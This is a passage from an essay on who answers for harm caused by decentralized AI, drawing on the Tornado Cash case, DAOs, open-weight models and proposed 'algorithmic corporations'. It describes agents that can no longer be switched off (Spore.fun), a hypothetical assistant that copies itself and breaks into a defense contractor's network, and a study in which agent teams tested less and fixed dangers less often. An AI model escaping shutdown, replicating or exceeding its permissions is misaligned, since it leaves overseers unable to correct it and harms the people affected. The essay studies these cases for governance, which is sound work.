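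The judges also relied on what he knew. He was in chat groups that discussed the thefts and the stolen money going into Tornado Cash, and he kept improving the software until his arrest. When victims or investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing.

Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* summarizes a criticism that the court never properly settled what Pertsev knew at the time of each act. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), an account by an advocacy group that sympathizes with him, reports that the appeal court had set no date as of mid-2026 and that the moderator of a panel with his lawyer hoped for a hearing in 2027.

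American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could try him on those again.

### What carries over to AI

Hu and Rong conclude from this case that neither the threat of imprisonment nor imprisonment itself affected how Tornado Cash operated. This is true of the code but doubtful for the number of people using it, which is what matters to a victim. Similarly, a court that cannot delete an AI system may still be able to make it hard to reach, pay for or trust.

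An AI agent should be easier to stop than the pools in one respect. The computers that run Ethereum keep the pools available as part of their ordinary work, and users cover the small cost of each transaction. A large AI model is far too big to run that way, so somebody has to supply powerful processors and somebody has to pay for them every month.

In another respect, the comparison is too optimistic. A mixer gets worse as people leave because a smaller crowd hides each user less well, but the stroke chatbot on the family computer would work just as well if the nephew were the only person still running it. Pressure on wallets and websites could therefore hurt a subscription agent much more than a downloaded model.

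Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI. Tornado Cash does the same thing every time, so its makers knew what it would do with stolen money. The adviser's developers could know that it would answer medical questions, but not what it would say about one man's blood thinners.

### Spore.fun and models trained by strangers

Hu and Rong's most extreme AI example is Spore.fun, where AI agents create new agents. Each new agent inherits its parent's settings with random changes, such as how often it posts online, and there have been five generations. The agents run on an open-source harness inside sealed processors, on machines from a decentralized market called Phala Network. Each agent issues its own digital token and pays for its own computing. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched the first agents can't inspect the later ones, take their money or switch them off.

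This account warrants some caution because it rests on an earlier study by the same two researchers, who don't describe anyone trying and failing to stop an agent. Spore.fun's makers may have lost control of individual agents, but the agents still depend on other people, which the word "self-sovereign" obscures. A sealed processor keeps the machine's owner from reading what is inside, but the owner can still shut the machine off. An agent that funds itself through its token needs people to keep buying the token.

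Decentralized training raises a similar worry earlier in a model's development. Hu and Rong use the term "No-Off Problem," which they take from a researcher named Long, for the danger that no one participant can halt a model that many are training together. Prime Intellect did only part of INTELLECT-2's training on strangers' machines. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was more ambitious because even pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, ran on the computers of participants who did not need to trust one another.

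Even if no one participant can stop a training run, it may still be possible to stop it. A run needs software to combine everyone's work and a rule for whose work counts, and whoever maintains these may well be able to end the run. Participants can also leave, and if enough do, training stops. Neither example has an accountability gap at the start, since a named company launched INTELLECT-2 and named researchers published a paper on Covenant-72B. Once copies of the finished weights circulate, they are as hard to recall as any other open-weight model's, but publishing the weights causes that problem regardless of who trained them.

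### Tracing responsibility to the launch

Hu and Rong claim that the category of a responsible agent is absent from the most decentralized systems. They contrast this with the problem of many hands, where responsible people exist.

Their own extreme case casts doubt on this. They imagine an agent that somebody deployed under a pseudonym, using models that unknown parties had altered. The people who did these things are no less responsible just because an investigator can't find them.

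In harder cases, we know who launched the system, but they have lost control of it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone who lacks control now can be responsible because of a choice they made when they still had it. The Dutch court reasoned in much the same way that Pertsev's inability to close the pools was no excuse, because he had helped design them so that nobody could.

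Tracing also shows why Spore.fun's agents can have a human author even though no person decides that a given offspring should exist. Someone who releases rabbits on an island doesn't decide which rabbits will be born there the following year, but they are still to blame for the ruined crops because everyone knows that rabbits multiply and eat crops.

Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether a developer who can't change the code should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it. The worry is reasonable, but tracing doesn't require eternal responsibility. A developer can't have a duty to stop a system that can no longer be stopped. Any blame is for launching it, and how much depends on what the developer knew or should have known at the time. On Parfit's Kantian View, that blame doesn't grow with every later user.

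This is why the criticism of the Dutch judgment matters. What Pertsev learned from chat groups after the 2020 ceremony can't make the decision to lock the pools any worse, but it does count against him for the features he added afterward, because he was still free not to build them.

An investigator who wants to trace a harm to a launch should therefore ask four things:

1. Who made the system hard to stop, and when?
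2. What harms of this kind could they have foreseen then?
3. Could they have kept a way to intervene, such as a time limit, a spending cap or a group of people able to pause it?
4. What did they go on doing after they learned of the harm?

There are reasons on both sides of the third question. The wrong people can gain control of a pause button, and a privacy tool that a government can switch off may be useless to a dissident hiding from that government. Someone who gave up control for such a reason, after weighing the dangers, may have acted reasonably. It is much harder to think of a good reason for making a health adviser impossible to correct.

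Tracing fails when the launch was reasonable. Suppose a careful team gives an agent a spending limit and a shutdown date, and outside experts test both. The agent then copies itself to a rented machine through a previously unknown processor flaw, and three generations later a copy defrauds a pensioner. No one deserves blame unless somebody learned of the copies and ignored them. This is a real responsibility gap, much like List's stampede, but it arises because everyone took proper care, and decentralization alone wouldn't produce it.

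### Funders, hosts and exchanges

Even if nobody is to blame, or whoever is to blame is in prison or unknown, somebody may be able to limit the damage. The machine's owner can stop renting it to the agent, an investor can stop buying the agent's token, and an exchange can refuse to convert its earnings into ordinary money. Once they receive good evidence of harm, they have at least some prospective responsibility to act. The experience of Tornado Cash suggests that their combined effect can be large.

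Speed matters because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Alqithami (2026) stresses in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can reverse a finalized blockchain payment, and that whoever holds an account's secret key controls its money. If the adviser's earnings are in an account whose key exists only inside a sealed processor, a court can order compensation, but no person may be able to pay it.

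These intermediaries can do less when they can't tell what they are supporting. The owner of a sealed machine may not know that it is running the adviser, and refusing all sealed jobs would also turn away a hospital that uses them to protect patients' records. An agent can also move to a less scrupulous supplier. If a thousand people each bought ten dollars' worth of the agent's token, it seems excessive to ask each of them to investigate, because each contributed so little. That reason doesn't excuse a fund that bought half the supply.

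Intermediaries may also be wrong. The companies that cut off Tornado Cash were following sanctions that an appeals court later found unlawful. By then most users had left. Cristodaro and colleagues note that the pressure had also stranded legitimate funds, and they suggest narrower measures, such as blocking particular accounts. The host of an AI agent should likewise start by blocking only the harmful version or function, if it can isolate it. The host should also tell users why and offer a way to appeal.

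### Building limits into the system

Hu and Rong propose relying less on instructions and more on design. A speed limit works only if drivers read and obey it, but a barrier down the middle of a motorway stops a car whatever the driver intends. They want similar barriers in the protocols that agents depend on, the shared technical rules for tasks such as making payments or renting computers.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. An agent that hasn't registered can't build a reputation there, and customers won't find it. ERC-8183, another Ethereum draft, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. If the confirmation never comes, the agent goes unpaid without a court having to find anyone.

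Neither standard would have done much to help the man who had the stroke. A protocol can block an unregistered agent or a missing signature, but it can't detect bad advice about blood thinners without an evaluator that can, and then we need to ask who chose that evaluator. An agent can also avoid both standards by operating where neither applies. And because neither standard requires a human to come forward, the family could still have nobody to sue even if the agent were properly registered.

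*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity scheme that tries to fill this last gap. A person signs a time-limited authorization for an agent and pledges money to cover harm it causes, and other checks aim to detect whether someone has secretly swapped the model. The scheme would help the family if the adviser's customers or payment company insisted on it. But a developer could pay someone with no assets or technical knowledge to sign, and the scheme would then identify that person rather than anyone with real control. A large pledge would protect the family better than a signature, since they could collect it even if the signer disappeared.

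The more serious objection is that protocol designers would also be unaccountable. Hu and Rong largely accept this. They expect power to pass to chip makers, blockchain software maintainers and certification bodies, which are often less accountable to the public than regulators are. They therefore set four conditions for this kind of governance.

For rules to be legitimate, the people who write them need some authority to do so. A parliament authorizes the building code that requires fire exits, but nobody has authorized a handful of engineers to decide which agents may trade. A vote of token holders is a poor substitute because it leaves out everyone without tokens, including most of the people an agent might hurt.

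Contestability means that people can challenge the rules and get them changed, for example through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date. Transparency requires designers to publish the code and explain in plain language what the protocol prevents and which trade-offs they made. Non-domination, an idea from Pettit's political philosophy, means that no designer, rich token holder or machine operator can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

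These conditions are sensible but hard to meet together. If a protocol can be corrected, whoever has the power to change it may come to dominate everyone else. Making the protocol unchangeable removes this danger but also makes every mistake permanent. The Tornado Cash pools were unchangeable in this way, so even their own DAO could not alter them. For a system that can injure people, permanent mistakes are usually worse, because a group that can change the rules can at least face a vote, a regulator or a court.

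Hu and Rong's best answer to the objection is that chip makers and maintainers are far fewer and easier to find than anonymous agents. But that answer also weakens their claim that ordinary regulation can't reach decentralized AI. If a government can find the company that makes the sealed processors, it can instruct, inspect and fine it. The four conditions that regulation depends on then hold again, but for different people.

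## Organize a collective so that someone answers for it

A government can give orders to a chip maker because the company has an address and a way of making decisions, but the hobbyists who fine-tune a popular model have neither. The token holders behind the health adviser can at least vote, but if a doctor writes to report a stroke, it may be nobody's job to read the letter. Several philosophers argue that people in this position can have a duty to organize.

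### Who has to start

Held gives the example of three passers-by who find a man bleeding under rubble. They could free him together, but they can't agree on how to do it, and he dies. Held thinks that if the right method wasn't obvious, we can't blame them for failing to use it, but we may still be able to blame them for failing to form a group that could choose a method. Tracy Isaacs, in *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011), calls such people a putative group, because they would become a real group if they all set out to. In her view, what each of them should do depends on what the group could achieve.

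Collins reaches a similar conclusion in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*. A group that doesn't exist can't have duties, and it is doubtful that an individual can have a duty to do what only a group can do. She therefore gives individuals "collectivisation duties" to take steps toward forming a group, which then has the duty to act. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues instead that even an unorganized collection of people can have an obligation, though on that view too somebody has to act first.

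A review of Collins's book *Group Duties* quotes a principle that helps to identify who should organize a collective. When no other group is better able to do what morality demands, the members of an unorganized group must respond to one another in order to get it done or form a group that can. Suppose health models need a shared test on questions about medication. Hugging Face or the developer of the base model could set one up far more easily than 500 fine-tuners who don't know one another, so the duty falls on them first. If they refuse, it passes to the fine-tuners, starting with those whose models have the most users. A DAO is already a group, so the duty there is to repair it, and that duty falls mainly on the large delegates and whoever runs the servers.

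The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave a different reason for sharing the work. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she considered people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Most have done nothing blameworthy, but they take part in a process that harms the workers, and Young thought this gives them a responsibility to join with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. A company that repackages models for millions of users has a lot of power, and a token holder who shares in the subscription income is privileged by the arrangement. The woman who wrote about ginger tea took part in the process too, but she has hardly any power or privilege, so on Young's view she would have to do very little.

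Even so, a duty to organize may be too demanding for small contributors. Someone who publishes one fine-tune for fun, and gets forty downloads, may also contribute to collective harms when she buys clothes, burns fuel and uses plastic. If each of these came with a duty to attend meetings, she would have little time for anything else. But the duty can be as small as running a test that somebody else has written and replying to reports of harm, which might take her an afternoon.

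*Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that a member's reasonable belief that others won't do their part isn't enough to excuse her from doing anything at all. She could, for example, announce that she will use the test if twenty others do, which commits her to nothing if they refuse.

Young wanted to keep this responsibility separate from blame. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people could then neglect it forever without becoming guilty of anything. Nussbaum seems right about the health adviser. A delegate who hasn't thought about how the DAO handles complaints may be innocent on the day of the stroke, but not a year later if there is still no one to read them.

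### What became of BLOOM's rules

More than 1,000 researchers organized themselves to build a language model in a project called BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. They also wrote an ethical charter, which treated responsibility for the work as both individual and shared, and a licence that listed forbidden uses.

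One forbidden use was giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on a variant also had to pass on the restrictions. If the stroke chatbot had been a variant of BLOOM, using it to answer the man's question would have broken the licence.

Other companies reused the licence's wording. Stability AI adapted it for Stable Diffusion in August 2022, including a ban on using the model to harm minors. SambaNova and Together kept the licence's restrictions when they released a chatbot based on BLOOM in 2023. Yet the lawsuit against Stability AI alleges that other people built "nudify" apps on its models.

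BigScience couldn't see what people did with their copies of BLOOM. It was a temporary research workshop and was never incorporated, so it was unclear who would investigate a violation or sue over it. Its members had organized well to build and release a model, but a duty to watch for harm lasts as long as people use it. A community that writes a similar licence should decide who will receive complaints after the founders move on.

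### Name a steward who can act

The simplest arrangement is to name a steward, a person who must answer reports of harm and make sure someone deals with them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two goals.

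A single agent usually struck a safer balance than a team of one manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or try to fix a danger they had found.

The researchers then tried telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety and fix any problem they saw, but this did not reliably help. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. Across all the models, it raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points compared with an ordinary team, and by about 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone. The document by itself didn't lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each coder's choices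 more cautious.

In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a safety lead alone gave mixed results. Combining a lead with a document was again the most reliable remedy, though with one model it closed only part of the gap.

These were all Claude models, and a human safety lead has worries that an AI agent may not, such as keeping a job or staying friends with the people whose work they criticize. The researchers also built the tasks so that more safety meant higher costs or fewer readers. A DAO's safety lead would have to defend choosing more safety to people whose income it reduces. Still, in the version that failed, every agent had permission to fix problems, but no single agent had the job of looking for them.

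Naming a person as responsible can also badly misplace blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators didn't realize that a valve was stuck open because a light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

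A DAO could easily do this to its steward. It might pay someone $500 a month to be its public face, give them neither the server password nor the test results, and dismiss them after the stroke. To judge whether a steward deserves blame, an investigator should ask what the steward could have done the day before. If the steward could only have sent an email, most of the blame belongs to whoever could have acted on it.

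A steward therefore needs access to test results, enough money to commission more, and the power to pause the adviser. When token holders overrule the steward, the DAO should publish the steward's objection next to the vote result, which makes it harder for the people who voted to go ahead to blame the steward later.

The DAO could also give the steward, or a small committee, a veto over changes that affect safety. Vetoes and similar powers have stopped several attempts to take over DAOs. A veto could have blocked the adviser's new instructions, but it would be useless if the original instructions were dangerous, so the power to pause matters too.

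Both powers let a few people defeat everyone else, and someone could bribe or threaten those few. Requiring two of three committee members to agree makes this harder. The DAO could also let a pause lapse after two weeks unless token holders extend it, although a low-turnout DAO might then restart a dangerous system by default. Requiring a new test before the restart would be safer. Hu and Rong point out that shared control, despite its wealthy voters and low participation, at least preserves people's ability to override the system.

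The steward of an open-weight model has fewer options because nobody can trace how people use published weights or make users adopt a correction, as Tse and colleagues note. Collecting reports of harm and maintaining a test would still be worth doing, even if half the people with copies never heard about either.

### Change how the votes count

A higher quorum can make it harder for a few people to decide everything, but it can also let one large delegate block every proposal. Suppose again that the adviser's five delegates have 42, 21, 15, 12 and 10 votes. The largest can meet a quorum of 40 alone. A quorum of 50 needs at least two delegates, and the other four can still meet it without the largest because together they have 58 votes. If the DAO raises the quorum to 60, the largest delegate can defeat any proposal by not voting.

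The quorum should therefore be higher than the largest delegate's votes but no higher than everyone else's total. No such number exists if one delegate has more than half the votes. A DAO could also set a lower quorum for restoring a safeguard than for removing one, so that apathy doesn't keep a dangerous change in place.

A cap on votes limits the largest delegate more directly. The table shows each delegate's share of power on the Banzhaf index, with no cap and with a cap of 20 votes. In both cases, a proposal needs more than half of the votes that count.

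| Delegate's votes | Share of power with no cap | Share of power with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 64% | 29% |
| 21 | 9% | 29% |
| 15 | 9% | 14% |
| 12 | 9% | 14% |
| 10 | 9% | 14% |

On paper, the largest delegate loses more than half of their power. But they could get around the cap by using several accounts, as with the cap proposed at Botto. A cap works only if the DAO checks its members' identities, and many members would resent that.

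Large token holders can also be useful. Yang (2025), in *How Emerging Technologies Reshape Governance and Market Practices through Disintermediation*, studied 42 cyberattacks in a sample of 115 DAOs and found that DAOs with more concentrated ownership recovered better. But Yang measured recovery by the return on the DAO's token, which matters far more to investors than to a man who has had a stroke. Voter turnout was highest where ownership was neither very concentrated nor very dispersed.

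Delegation is easier to defend, since it gave most ENS token holders a say in the average vote. But as Madhwal and colleagues note, voting power can become concentrated among a few active delegates. Delegations that expire after a year would make holders reconsider their choice, but those who forgot to renew would drop out of voting, and the DAO might then struggle to meet its quorum.

Better discussion might bring in more voters too. Yang matched forum discussions in 71 DAOs with 11,489 proposals and found that turnout was higher when people gave more reasons for their positions. The score for giving reasons ranged only from 0.22 to 0.27, and going from the bottom of that range to the top corresponds to about 1% more voters and 2% more tokens. The reported increases of 19.5% in voters and 47.4% in tokens are for a rise of a full point in the score.

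The discussion may not have caused even those small differences, since an important proposal can attract both careful arguments and more votes. Some of Yang's other results change direction between analyses. For instance, when a few people wrote most of the replies, token turnout was lower in one analysis and higher in another. A DAO that wants many more people to have a say should probably start with delegation.

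### Publish reasons and keep records

Reasons for votes are worth publishing even if they don't raise turnout. If the adviser's DAO had required delegates to explain their votes, somebody would have had to write down why they thought the cautious instructions were unnecessary. An investigator could also have seen what the delegates knew and considered.

Delegates' lawyers may advise them to write as little as possible, because a published reason can become evidence against them. If a form asks about "risks", delegates will also soon answer "none". A specific question is better, such as what the adviser replied when the proposer asked it about blood thinners.

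For open-weight models, the most useful record stays with the file. It should list the parent models, the training data, the tests and someone to contact. The host can add a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Users can then check that they have the tested version.

Such records would have saved the man's family a lot of work, and they are easy to keep. But they depend on honesty, and someone who makes a model for abuse can lie or upload it elsewhere. They also threaten the privacy of hobbyists who publish under pseudonyms. A host could reduce that problem by disclosing real names only when a court orders it to.

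### Set money aside

A compensation fund can pay a victim before investigators settle who was at fault. But a fund that starts from nothing grows slowly. Suppose the adviser has 50,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month, and it saves 2% of its income. It would set aside $120,000 a year and need almost 17 years to save the $2 million that a court might award one stroke victim.

Insurance can cover a large claim from the first year, and an insurer has a reason to ask for test results before setting a price. But the insurer may exclude medical advice, or refuse to deal with a DAO that has no legal form. A DAO might sensibly insure against large claims and pay small ones from a fund. Someone outside the DAO should decide the claims, because token holders would otherwise vote on whether to spend their own money.

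Hobbyists who give models away earn nothing from them to set aside, so the money for any fund covering their models will have to come from hosts, base developers and companies that profit from the variants. A modest contribution seems fair because these companies already benefit from the hobbyists' unpaid work, though they may object to paying for strangers' mistakes.

### A corporation run by AI agents

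It may be hard even to tell which AI agent did something. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts that its agent approved the connection.

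Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp. AI agents run it, but humans own it, and a public register identifies the owners. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action counts as the corporation's only if it is digitally signed with the corporation's secret key or with a more limited permission derived from it. For example, the agent in charge could let one copy spend up to $100 and let another only view the network settings. If something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the permission back to the corporation and its owners. The corporation can't blame a subordinate agent, because the law wouldn't recognize that agent as a separate legal entity.

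If an A-corp ran the health adviser, the man would know whom to sue. Anonymous token holders would have to identify themselves to own one, which is a main purpose of the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues advise against building A-corps on a blockchain because they want the state to be able to identify the people behind an agent.

The man might still get little money. Owners would normally have limited liability, as in an LLC, though courts could make them pay if they had left the corporation with too little money. Arbel and colleagues argue that this limit would encourage people to register, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented would deter nobody. But making them pay would compensate the victim, so an A-corp that gives medical advice should have to hold enough money or insurance to pay for a serious injury.

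Arbel and colleagues also hope A-corps would influence the agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and a corporation that loses a lawsuit has less of both. The agents in charge would then have a reason to supervise the others, whether or not they can feel anything. This could plausibly deter an agent from breaking the law to get a job done faster, but it is less clear that it would prevent an ordinary mistake about blood thinners.

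Registration couldn't remain voluntary, because a pedestrian can't check the credentials of the AI driving a car. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to register, and require businesses to check that they have. The register doesn't exist yet. If it did, these rules could cover the subscription adviser, but probably not the fine-tuned model that answers questions on the family computer.

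### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Any one of these is a reason to change the arrangement before the system hurts someone:

- Members give different answers when asked who handles reports of harm, or the last report is still waiting for a reply.
- The steward could not have paused the system yesterday without someone else's permission.
- One delegate can meet the quorum alone, or can stop everyone else from meeting it.
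- Members have raised safety objections, but none has ever delayed or changed a proposal.
- Someone with the server password has changed the system and left no record of it.
- The file or instructions in use are not the ones that somebody tested.
- The fund and the insurance together would not pay for one serious injury.
- A steward has lost the job over a failure, and the next steward has the same powers as the last.
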